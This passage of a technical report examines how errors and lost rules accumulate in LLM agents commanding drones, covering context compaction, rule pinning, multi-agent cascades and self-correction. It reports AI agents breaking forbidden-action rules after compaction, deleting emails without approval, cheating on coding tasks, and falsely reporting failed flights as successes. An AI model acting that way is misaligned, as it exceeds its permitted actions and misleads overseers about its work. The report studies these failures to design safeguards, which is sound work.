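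### What happens when compaction deletes a rule

The effect of deletion is the best measured of the four. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduces ConstraintRot, a benchmark of nine simulated office and software tasks. Each session begins with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. After a long series of harmless tasks, the agent receives a request that would break the rule if the agent simply carried it out. A program checks the agent's tool call, for instance the recipient's address, so the score does not depend on another model's judgment. Seven models ran each task three times under each condition. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent took the forbidden action.

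| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

In the 189 sessions where models could still read the rule, none broke it. This is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule, but each figure comes from 27 sessions, so the difference could be chance.

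Violations were closely linked to the rule's deletion. Chen had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted sessions. By majority vote, it survived in 18, none of which ended in a violation. Of the 63 sessions where it was missing, 40% ended in a violation. GLM-5.1 also broke the rule in 60% of sessions when Chen removed it from a summary by hand, and in none when Chen put it back.

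GLM's perfect score in the table came from the summaries it wrote. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53% of sessions, whereas DeepSeek broke them in only 13% when it acted on GLM's. A developer who tests the model that gives the commands, but then has a cheaper one write the summaries, has not tested the component that mattered more here.

The effect of compaction also depended on the type of rule. Five of the nine tasks involved organisational policies, such as a $100 spending limit or an approved region for new software. The other four involved safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the policies and by 6 for the norms. Models are trained to follow the safety norms and often do so even when nobody states them, so removing the text leads to fewer additional violations.

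Most engagement restrictions resemble the organisational policies in that a model has to be told about them. A model might refuse to bomb a hospital without being told to, but a command to fly to a point 840 metres east is ordinary, and only this mission's rule forbids the route. A model also couldn't know from its training that a particular bridge is a restricted target.

The 30% figure is specific to Chen's set-up, which summarized the history very briefly. With a 300-word limit on the summary, 7% of sessions ended in a violation, and with a 15-word limit, 28% did. Four rounds of compaction raised the violation rate to 78%. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but did not raise them when the rule was in the system message, which holds the standing instructions that many agent frameworks preserve.

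### Compaction in longer runs

Agents that work for hours lose rules in the same way. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on tasks that required rebuilding a program without seeing its source code. The opening message contained three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original program. The instructions for summarizing the agent's context asked for constraints to be kept, but the first summary lacked an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary was based on the one before, so a lost rule did not come back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

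Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same no matter how often compaction occurred. A developer who measured only whether the drones finished their lanes could therefore miss that the agent had lost the hospital rule.

Prohibitions also disappear more often than goals. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that people gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Their explanation is that an agent can infer from the files on disk what it is building, while a prohibition exists only in the context. In the hospital search, telemetry would show which lanes the drones had flown, but not where the operator had forbidden them to go.

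*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of the rules on average. The researchers tested mostly small open models and inserted most of the rules into unrelated conversations, which may have made the models less likely to keep them. In one setting, about 90% of the rules survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew towards 100,000 tokens.

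If each step of the search adds 500 tokens and the orchestrator compacts the context at 10,000, the first two compactions come at about steps 20 and 40. If each compaction had a 37% chance of deleting the hospital rule, as in the coding sessions, the rule would be gone by step 48 in 60% of missions. A model that can read a million tokens would not need to compact during such a short mission, but a small model on a drone might. Chen cites practitioners who compact at as few as 5,000 tokens. Orchestrators usually compact when the context is nearly full or at regular intervals, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that neither method takes account of what the agent is doing.

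In those missions, every command from step 20 to step 47 could be correct, so a test that scored commands individually would find no error in them. The command at step 48 would also be reasonable given the text the model had.

### Rules that agents break while they can read them

Before 2025, researchers had found that models made poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Newer models still neglect some information. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage, which found that agents became less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation went on, even without compaction.

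A related failure is goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call it a typical failure on long tasks. Compaction can cause it directly. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In one of those sessions, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

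When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A missing rule cannot explain these cases. The summary may have led the agent to treat the deletions as already approved by the user.

Pressure to finish had little effect in a larger experiment. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in simulated jobs such as managing mailboxes and releasing software. They varied whether the task was urgent, whether the rule was in the context and whether the forbidden action was possible. Agents that could read the rule hardly ever broke it, whether or not the task was urgent. When the rule was missing and the forbidden action was possible, agents took it in 55% of runs. In a separate comparison, the violation rate was 0% when compaction kept the rules and 87% when it left them out.

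Ying and colleagues removed the rules deliberately, so their rates measure how much a missing rule matters, not how often one goes missing. The prompt also merely told the agent that the job was urgent, and the agent always had a permitted way to finish it. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do if its drone's battery were draining and the only quick route crossed the hospital.

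Results from the program-rebuilding tasks suggest that harder work can lead to more violations. In Salle and colleagues' runs, models began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cheated in most of its runs although it seldom needed compaction. They did not establish whether the models overlooked the rules or reasoned their way around them.

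### From office rules to no-strike lists

None of these experiments used a no-strike list or a vehicle, and there is no known public test of a language model against a real list. The findings about deletion should apply here too, because a model can't follow an instruction that software has removed, whatever it covers. Rules specific to one organisation or mission should also be more vulnerable than others.

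The rates may not hold for military systems, because a developer could train a model to respect restrictions or write a summariser that always keeps them. But when a large model rewrites an order for smaller ones, as Fury's reportedly does, it can leave out part of it, as can happen in compaction.

The tests also differ from the search in how the rule comes up. Chen's final request calls directly for the forbidden email, which might remind a model of the rule if the rule is still in its context. In the search, nobody asks the second drone to fly over the hospital. The model picks a route for another reason and has to notice the conflict itself. These experiments provide little evidence of how often models miss such conflicts. For a no-strike list, that may be the most important failure, since a model can't tell from a target's coordinates that it is a clinic.

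### Reminders and pinned rules

An orchestrator can repeat the rule from time to time. Reminders are simple to add, but a later compaction can delete them like any other text, and the inbox experiment shows that one reminder may not be enough.

Chen's repair, called constraint pinning, is more systematic. Software stores the rule separately, restores its exact wording after every compaction and checks that it is there. One pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 sessions. The models did not become too cautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the context but not pinned.

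Pinning works only for a rule that someone can quote, so it would not help an operator who said that the usual restrictions applied. A forged message that claims the operator's authority can still cause some models to abandon a pinned rule, and Chen concludes that genuine rule changes need a trusted channel outside the model's text.

Pinning also requires identifying which rules to pin. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract them from the conversation. This preserved over 90% of the rules, and the agent then complied in 93% to 96% of test questions. An orchestrator could avoid the extraction step by giving the operator a separate field for restrictions.

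Pinning is also better suited to a few rules than to a long list. Chen found no violations when 15 irrelevant rules were pinned alongside the relevant one. A no-strike list with 1,000 entries would take 47,000 tokens at the same length per entry, and the model would have to find the relevant entry at each step. Using conventional software to look up the entries near a proposed route and show the model only those would be more practical.

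### Checks outside the model

The same software can also reject a command whose route crosses a listed boundary, as a geofence does. This check does not depend on how the model reads the rule, so it works even if the model deleted, neglected, reinterpreted or failed to recognise the rule, provided the list has the correct location for the hospital.

Some restrictions need judgement and can't be drawn on a map. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, a protected site near a lawful target does not automatically rule out an attack. The commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Software can detect that a strike would fall close to a listed clinic and hold the command, but a person has to make that comparison. Pinned text is still useful for instructing the model to report such cases instead of deciding them.

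Lists also change during a mission, so a pinned copy of an old list can mislead the agent. The American instruction warns that delays in distributing changes increase the risk of unintended damage. Commands may add a site before they have verified it, but normally only the regional commander or a delegate may remove one, with exceptions for urgent cases and for troops under fire. An orchestrator could likewise apply additions as soon as they arrive and removals only with authenticated approval.

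If jamming cuts the link, the drones have only the last list they received. A field clinic that opened after that is not on it, so neither a pinned rule nor a boundary check can protect the clinic. The software could at least give the list an expiry time, as it can for commands, and refuse to release a weapon once the list expires while letting the search continue.

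## How errors spread between agents that share a mission

So far, one model has directed all three drones in the hospital search. Suppose each drone has its own agent, as the vehicles in Scout AI's demonstration reportedly did, and the operator has divided the area into sectors A, B and C. The second drone's agent reports "sector B is clear" when the drone has flown over only half of that sector, and the truck is in the other half. The other two agents can read this false report and act on it.

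### Cascades and common faults

A cascade is an error that one agent accepts from another and acts on. The false report starts a cascade if the first drone's agent reads it and drops sector B from its own plans. If that agent checks the report and rejects it, the error does not spread.

Several agents can also be wrong at once without a cascade. Their errors may be unrelated, as when one misreads a battery level and another picks the wrong lane. They may also come from a common fault, which is a single weakness that affects several agents at the same time. If all three agents run the same model, and that model tends to mistake a truck under a net for a hedge, each is likely to make the mistake without receiving any message. Shared software can have the same effect. For example, DroneServer's invented battery charge of 10% could have misled every agent that asked for a reading.

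An agent that checks a message before acting on it can stop a cascade, but it will probably miss errors that come from a weakness it shares with the sender.

Cascading errors were common in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In ten runs, the manager of a team passed on a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the other agents never saw the real question. An agent other than the one at fault, its orchestrator or a designated verifier flagged the problem in only three runs. The tasks were mostly answering questions and writing programs, and none involved vehicles.

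### One false report in three arrangements

How far the report about sector B travels depends on how the designers have arranged the agents.

With a central planner, one model reads all the telemetry and commands every drone, so there is no second agent to pass the error to. The planner writes that sector B is clear and later reads its own statement as fact. The drone's recorded path, which covers only half the sector, may be in the planner's context, so it could still discover the mistake. If it doesn't, the mistake affects all three drones, because the planner commands them all from the same record.

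In a hierarchy, a supervisor assigns sectors and the agents on the drones report back. If an agent wrongly reports that sector B is finished, the supervisor may receive only that sentence, without the drone's path or pictures. It then marks the sector as finished and sends a second drone to help in sector C. Designers can add a check at the supervisor, such as software that compares each report with the drone's path. But if the supervisor accepts the report, the other agents receive orders based on it and have little reason to question them.

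When the agents message one another as peers, the second drone's agent sends its report to both of the others. The first drone's agent uses the report to plan and repeats in its next message that sector B is clear. The third agent now has two reports that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same half-finished flight. If every report included the identity and time of the original observation, the third agent could detect that both reports were based on the same one.

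Suppose the third drone glimpses the truck at the edge of sector B. Its agent can tell the others directly, which is an advantage of this arrangement, but the others outnumber it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents critiqued one another's probability estimates and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In another case, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, and the agents were making forecasts rather than flying drones.

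### A central planner with up to 30 drones

*MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a single planner can direct a simulated fleet. The benchmark contains 75 mission sessions of 20 tasks each, for 1,500 tasks in all. A third of the sessions centre on searching areas, a third on assigning drones to targets, and a third on a mixture of assignment and patrol. Each session has 3 to 30 drones, 3 to 100 targets and 6 to 100 obstacles.

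The planner can read the order and the state of each drone, but a target or obstacle appears only when a drone comes close enough to perceive it. The planner therefore has to send drones to search before it can decide how to act on what they find. The platform scores the tasks with 9,396 hidden checks, such as whether a particular drone reached a particular target. Each task has between 1 and 39 checks, with a median of 4, and passes only if the drones meet its conditions.

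Zhang and colleagues compared their Agent4Drone with ReAct, a standard loop in which a model reasons, acts and reads the result. Agent4Drone adds a shared memory and separate stages for planning and verification.

| Agent | Model | Tasks passed | Checks passed | Tasks with no check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Doubao-2-Pro | 30.6% | 43.1% | 32.4% |
| ReAct | Qwen3.5 | 41.9% | 56.3% | 22.2% |
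| ReAct | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.6% | 73.1% | 7.9% |
| Agent4Drone | Doubao-2-Pro | 57.9% | 72.0% | 12.9% |
| Agent4Drone | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.6% | 80.8% | 6.8% |
| Agent4Drone | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.3% | 82.8% | 6.2% |

The added structure helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Agent4Drone passed 211 tasks that ReAct had failed, but failed 111 that ReAct had passed.

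Even the best combination often failed when several drones had to work together. It passed 98% of basic operations and 97% of deliveries, but only 70% of searches and 54% of the tasks that required coordination. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with flying. The drones flew the ordered distance and direction in 99% of the relevant checks, but the right drone reached its target in only 65%, and the target appeared in the required photograph in 52%. In many failures, the planner completed most of the task but missed one drone or one target.

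Checks on whether a required area had been fully searched failed 20% of the time, compared with 15% for ReAct with the same model. A planner that declared an incompletely searched area clear would be making the mistake in sector B. Zhang and colleagues say future agents should avoid premature or inconsistent claims of completion.

The agents also had help they wouldn't get on a real mission. They could ask the platform whether a task had passed, and Agent4Drone used the answer to decide whether to try again. Between tasks, the platform landed every drone and reset its battery, so a mistake could carry over only through the drones' positions. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how errors build up over a long mission, and because each fleet has only one planner, it can't measure how they spread between agents. COLA, the prototype described earlier, had a supervisor and three agents below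 it, but its four live flights are too few to show how often a false report spreads.

### Whether more agents make more errors

The most direct comparison of agent arrangements comes from research that didn't involve vehicles. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget.

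The study included a single agent, independent agents whose answers the system joined without comparing them, agents under an orchestrator, agents that debated as equals, and a hybrid in which agents had an orchestrator but also sent some messages to each other.

| Arrangement | Average success | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 47% | 35% | 57% | 7 |
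| Independent agents | 37% | 55% | 17% | 11 |
| Equals | 48% | 61% | 33% | 26 |
| Orchestrator | 46% | 63% | 28% | 28 |
| Hybrid | 45% | 60% | 35% | 44 |

Teams of agents did far better than a single agent at financial analysis and far worse at planning in Minecraft. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, each move depends on the one before, and the teams created unnecessary subtasks, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see. Searching three separate sectors seems more like financial analysis, while following one truck between sectors seems more like Minecraft, because where the drones should go next depends on what the last one saw.

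Kim and colleagues report that independent agents "amplify trace-level errors 17.2×", compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run. For task failures, Kim and colleagues give a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. A 17-fold increase in task failures would have been impossible, since a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks. In their statistical model, the larger figures also had no significant effect on success once the model included other measures of coordination.

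According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if *n* agents make independent errors and nobody checks their work, the team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent with one part of the task. For example, if each of three agents has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing its sector, there is a 14% chance that at least one does so. A single agent that searched all three sectors with the same error rate would also fail 14% of the time, so the extra risk in this example comes from searching more ground rather than from using more agents. Using more agents does add risk when they misunderstand one another or act on one another's mistakes.

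The orchestrator appeared to catch some errors. Agents left out information they needed in 8% of cases under an orchestrator, compared with 16% to 25% for a single agent. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred in 2% of cases under an orchestrator and 12% in the hybrid. The hybrid had more channels and rules, and so more opportunities for confusion.

These results may overstate the disadvantages of using a team of drones. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget among the agents, so each had less computing power for reasoning, but three drones with their own computers would not have to share. On the other hand, the benchmarks had no radio links that could fail, and extra turns used only tokens. Drones that exchange messages before deciding also give the truck more time to move.

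### Failures of communication and failures of design

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in teams of agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read 150 records of runs and developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied it to 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts. None of the tasks involved vehicles, and the agents mostly used models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations.

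About 44% of the failures concerned system design, including agents repeating steps or not recognising that they had finished. Another 32% were classed as "inter-agent misalignment", and 24% as poor verification. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how likely a run is to fail.

The middle category overstates the trouble between agents. Its largest item, at 13% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information accounts for about 1% of failures, ignoring another agent's input for 2%, and failing to ask for clarification for 7%. Even a small omission can make a run fail. In one example, an agent operating a phone app had read that the username must be a phone number but did not tell its supervisor, which kept trying to log in with an email address.

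A message that arrives intact and on time can be just as harmful if it is false, for example if an agent reports "sector B is clear" when it isn't. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether a program compiled. In one framework, adding a check against the overall goal of the task raised the success rate by 15.6%. For the search, the equivalent check would be whether the drones have looked at every part of the area, not whether every agent has sent a report.

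### Checkers that fail together

Suppose two agents inspect the same pictures of a sector, and each misses a truck 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, which is one-twentieth of the rate for a single agent.

Reliability engineers use a common-cause model when the failures might not be independent. It divides each checker's failures into a share β that strikes both checkers at once and a remainder that strikes each one separately. If *q* is the failure rate of one checker, the chance that both fail is approximately

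βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a fifth of failures are shared, β is 0.2. Shared failures contribute 0.2 × 5% = 1% and separate failures contribute 4% × 4% = 0.16%, for a total of about 1.2%. The second checker therefore makes a missed truck about four times less likely, instead of 20 times.

| Share of failures in common | Both of two checkers fail | All three of three checkers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
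| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If each checker fails 5% of the time and a fifth of those failures are shared, adding a third checker of the same kind barely helps, because all the checkers still fail together 1% of the time. Reducing the shared portion of failures from 20% to 5% helps more than adding the third checker.

The 20% is only an example, and no study in this section measured the share for agents that interpret drone pictures. That share could be high when the agents run the same model on the same picture. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a verifier adds little when it has the same information as the agent it checks.

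Using different models might lower the share, but it can mean accepting a weaker one. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Under an orchestrator, mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams working as equals scored 2 points higher. A different view of the same place may be safer, for example from a second drone that approaches from the other side or carries an infrared camera, because it changes the evidence without requiring a weaker model.

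### When another agent helps

There are good reasons to use several agents. Two drones that see the same place from different angles can correct each other, and a team can continue after losing a member. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) bases its design on redundancy and agreement between agents, on the grounds that improving each agent separately is not enough.

Suppose a central planner has a 10% chance of being cut off during the mission, which would leave its three drones without direction. If each drone carried an agent that could take over, and each agent had the same 10% chance of failing independently, all three would fail in only 0.1% of missions. But jamming or a software fault could disable all of them together. If a fifth of each agent's failures came from such shared causes, all three would fail in about 2% of missions, which is still a fifth of the central planner's failure rate.

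Cross-checking can also cause more false alarms. Suppose a sector counts as clear only when two agents agree that it is, and each agent has a 5% chance of reporting a truck that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the drones would return to almost 10% of empty sectors. This may be acceptable if the agents miss fewer trucks and the drones have enough battery for the extra flights.

A supervisor that passes on reports can introduce errors too, so more accurate agents need a more reliable supervisor. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are false and the supervisor catches half of those. The supervisor reduces the number of false reports only if it distorts fewer than 2.6% of the true ones. If only 1% of the agent's reports are false, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

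Kim and colleagues similarly found that extra agents tended to reduce success on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. The threshold is uncertain because the study covered only six benchmarks. *ToMAS* (2026) also cites studies in which simpler systems generally outperformed more complex ones given the same budget. An orchestrator that already does well with one planner may therefore gain nothing from splitting the planner into several agents, unless the system needs several to keep working when a link is lost.

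Adding agents is most likely to reduce errors when the agents can work on separate sectors and when the recipient of a report can check it against evidence the sender did not use. It is likely to multiply errors when each decision depends on the last, or when agents pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so a developer can't show that a team is safe by testing its agents one at a time.

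The second drone's agent could send its recorded path with its report, and conventional software could compare the path with the boundaries of sector B. That software is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the model, so it would detect that the drone had searched only half the sector, even if all three agents had accepted the report. It would not detect the error if the drone flew over a truck under a net and the model took it for a hedge.

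## Whether self-checking and replanning stop the accumulation

An orchestrator could check each decision in the hospital search before acting on the next. If the checks fixed most mistakes and introduced none, the 99% model's chance of an error-free mission would rise well above 55%. But real checks also raise false alarms, and a model that responds to one may replace a good decision with a bad one.

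### What a check has to achieve

The case for checking depends on four conditions. An error must leave a trace, such as a position report that contradicts the plan. The verifier (whatever does the checking) must detect that trace. The repair must work, and the check must not introduce errors into correct steps.

The first three premises determine the repair rate d, the share of errors that the check finds and fixes. If 80% of errors leave a trace, the verifier notices 80% of those and 80% of the repairs work, then d is only 51%. The fourth premise depends on the false-alarm rate f, the share of sound steps that the check flags, and on b, the probability that a false alarm breaks a sound step. If the model's error rate is e per step, the rate that remains after checking is

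e(1 − d) + (1 − e)fb

The first term is the rate of errors that survive the check, and the second is the rate of errors that the check creates. Suppose e is 1%, d is 80%, f is 5% and b is 10%. The check then misses errors in 0.2% of steps and creates them in another 0.5%. b can easily reach 10%. If a false alarm makes the model replan and take ten extra steps, each with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one new mistake is 9.6%.

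| Model's error rate | Errors repaired | False alarms | Error rate after checking | Chance that all 60 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No check | No check | 1% | 55% |
| 1% | 80% | None | 0.2% | 89% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 0.7% | 66% |
| 1% | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 46% |
| 0.1% | No check | No check | 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 0.5% | 73% |

A check helps only if it repairs more faulty steps than it spoils sound ones. This gets harder as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to repair and more sound steps to spoil. The check that raises the chance of completing a task from 55% to 66% for a model that gets 99% of steps right would lower it from 94% to 73% for a model that gets 99.9% right.

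### Asking a model to review its own answer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some successes reported in that period depended on giving the model information about the right answer, which an agent in the field would not have. Part of the difficulty was finding the mistake. Tyen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model that can correct an error once someone has located it may be unable to find the error itself.

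Those results concern older models. Later results are mixed, depending mostly on whether revision corrects more answers than it spoils. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers to questions on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal inference. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test.

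Zhang measures a recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and a harm rate, the share of right answers that it spoils. These rates correspond to d and fb in the formula above. On the reading test, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and Olmo-3.1-32B fixed 21%, but Llama spoiled 5.4% of its right answers, against 1.4% for Olmo. Both models were right more than 85% of the time to begin with, so the harm rate applied to many more answers than the recovery rate did. As a result, Llama's accuracy fell while Olmo's rose.

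Even Olmo's rates would cut the chance of completing the hospital search without errors from 55% to 27% for a model with an error rate of 1% per step. A model would probably doubt a routine flight command less often than a tricky reading question, so this is not a forecast. Still, a review that repairs 21% of errors helps this model only if it spoils fewer than about one correct step in 480.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the reading test, and all five lowered average accuracy. Instructions that pushed harder for a change of answer increased the number of correct answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected. An orchestrator that tells its model to look hard for mistakes may therefore get more false alarms.

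Stav and colleagues got better results by choosing tasks where review could reasonably be expected to help. They tested five models, including versions of Gemini Pro, on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games. With the models' results combined, revision improved the score on every benchmark. The largest gains were on SAT, a puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

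The models changed more right answers to wrong ones when the questions were harder to verify. Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered 34% of a set of expert-level questions correctly. When it revised, it changed 11% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong, so it lost more than a quarter of its initially correct answers. Checking a route against a list of heights and boundaries resembles SAT, but an agent reconsidering a blurred shape on camera is in a position more like that of the models answering the expert questions.

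Better models may not be better at correcting their remaining errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were deeper. If the same is true of agents, e and d would both fall as models improve. Stav and colleagues suggest a less worrying possibility, that Gemini Pro gained little from review because a reasoning model may already correct itself before giving its first answer.

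The evidence on agents that act over many steps is weaker than the evidence from these question-and-answer tests. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, examined Qwen3-8B on two tests of tool use and had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judge each step. The agent recovered from 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that contained errors. Qwen3-8B is a small model, but Fury's vehicles reportedly carried models of about the same size. If the 99% model repaired 19% of its errors and introduced no new ones in the process, its chance of completing a mission with no unrepaired errors would rise only from 55% to 61%.

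Li and Cai also trained the model to recover. They restarted it from points where earlier runs had gone wrong or begun to loop, gave it a hint from a stronger model, and rewarded it when the new attempt did better. They removed the hints during the training updates so that the model would learn to notice errors and loops without help. The trained agents recovered more often, which suggests that poor recovery depends partly on what developers train for.

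### Failed flights that models reported as successes

DroneServer's flight records provide evidence about the first two premises when a model flies a drone. Models reported 62 of the 123 failed trials to the operator as successes, and 30 of these false reports repeated a message that DroneServer had composed. Ramos Silva and Burke had removed 18 more such reports by repairing the server before the final count.

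Models reported success in all 20 trials in which they took "accepted" to mean "arrived". A model that reviewed its context could easily have confirmed the mistake, because the context contained a reply of "success". Models also made false reports after using `hold_position`, a tool whose one-line description suggests a pause, although the call returns immediately. They reported holds of about ten seconds, but the server's clock showed 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. They had no clock of their own, so rereading the same text would not have exposed the error.

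No model claimed success in the 18 failures where the error was plainly visible. With so few trials, that result is still consistent with a true false-claim rate of up to about 15%. But the contrast with the other failures is large, which suggests that developers can reduce false reports by making errors visible. A reply such as "command accepted, drone 58 metres from destination" would show the model that the drone had not arrived.

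The server's messages do not account for the other 32 false reports. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the model typically failed to notice that the claim of success contradicted the telemetry in the same message. In those cases, the model had evidence of the error.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the failed team runs they examined for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 41 of the 68 runs that contained evidence against the error, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

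### A million steps without an error

Voting is another way to check a step, and it has worked on very long chains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

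The system made a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement. The system sampled replies to the same prompt until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were very long or wrongly formatted, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

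If each reply is right with probability p, the replies are independent, and the wrong ones all agree with one another (the worst case), then the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps when p = 99% and about once in a billion when p = 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so long tasks require few extra votes per step. In the hospital search, a lead of three would raise the 99% model's chance of an error-free mission from 55% to 99.99%. The model can generate the votes in parallel, so most steps would take little extra time.

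The calculation depends on mistakes being independent, and Meyerson and colleagues found that they mostly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. In the full solution, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance until the system discarded long and misformatted replies.

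The puzzle also removes most of what makes a drone mission difficult. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately included a strategy they knew to be correct in the prompts, to test whether models can carry out instructions separately from whether they can devise them. The prompt also described the state of the puzzle completely, each step had one right answer, and the disks stayed where the model put them. In a drone search for a truck, nobody can supply a procedure that is known to find it, and the truck may drive away during the vote. If the record wrongly lists the second drone's lane as finished, every voter reads the same error. Voters that run the same model on the same picture are also likely to share mistakes.

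Votes on routes would also be harder to count. Meyerson and colleagues counted two replies as the same vote only if they matched exactly, but two good routes around a hospital may differ by a few metres. Software could group similar routes, though it would need a rule for how similar they must be.

Voting can fail on a puzzle with a known procedure too. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which two equal rows of pieces have to swap places. The models were given the strategy and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side, although a puzzle with 12 a side takes only 168 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Extra votes make the wrong move more likely to win on these hard steps. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers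 agree, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead.

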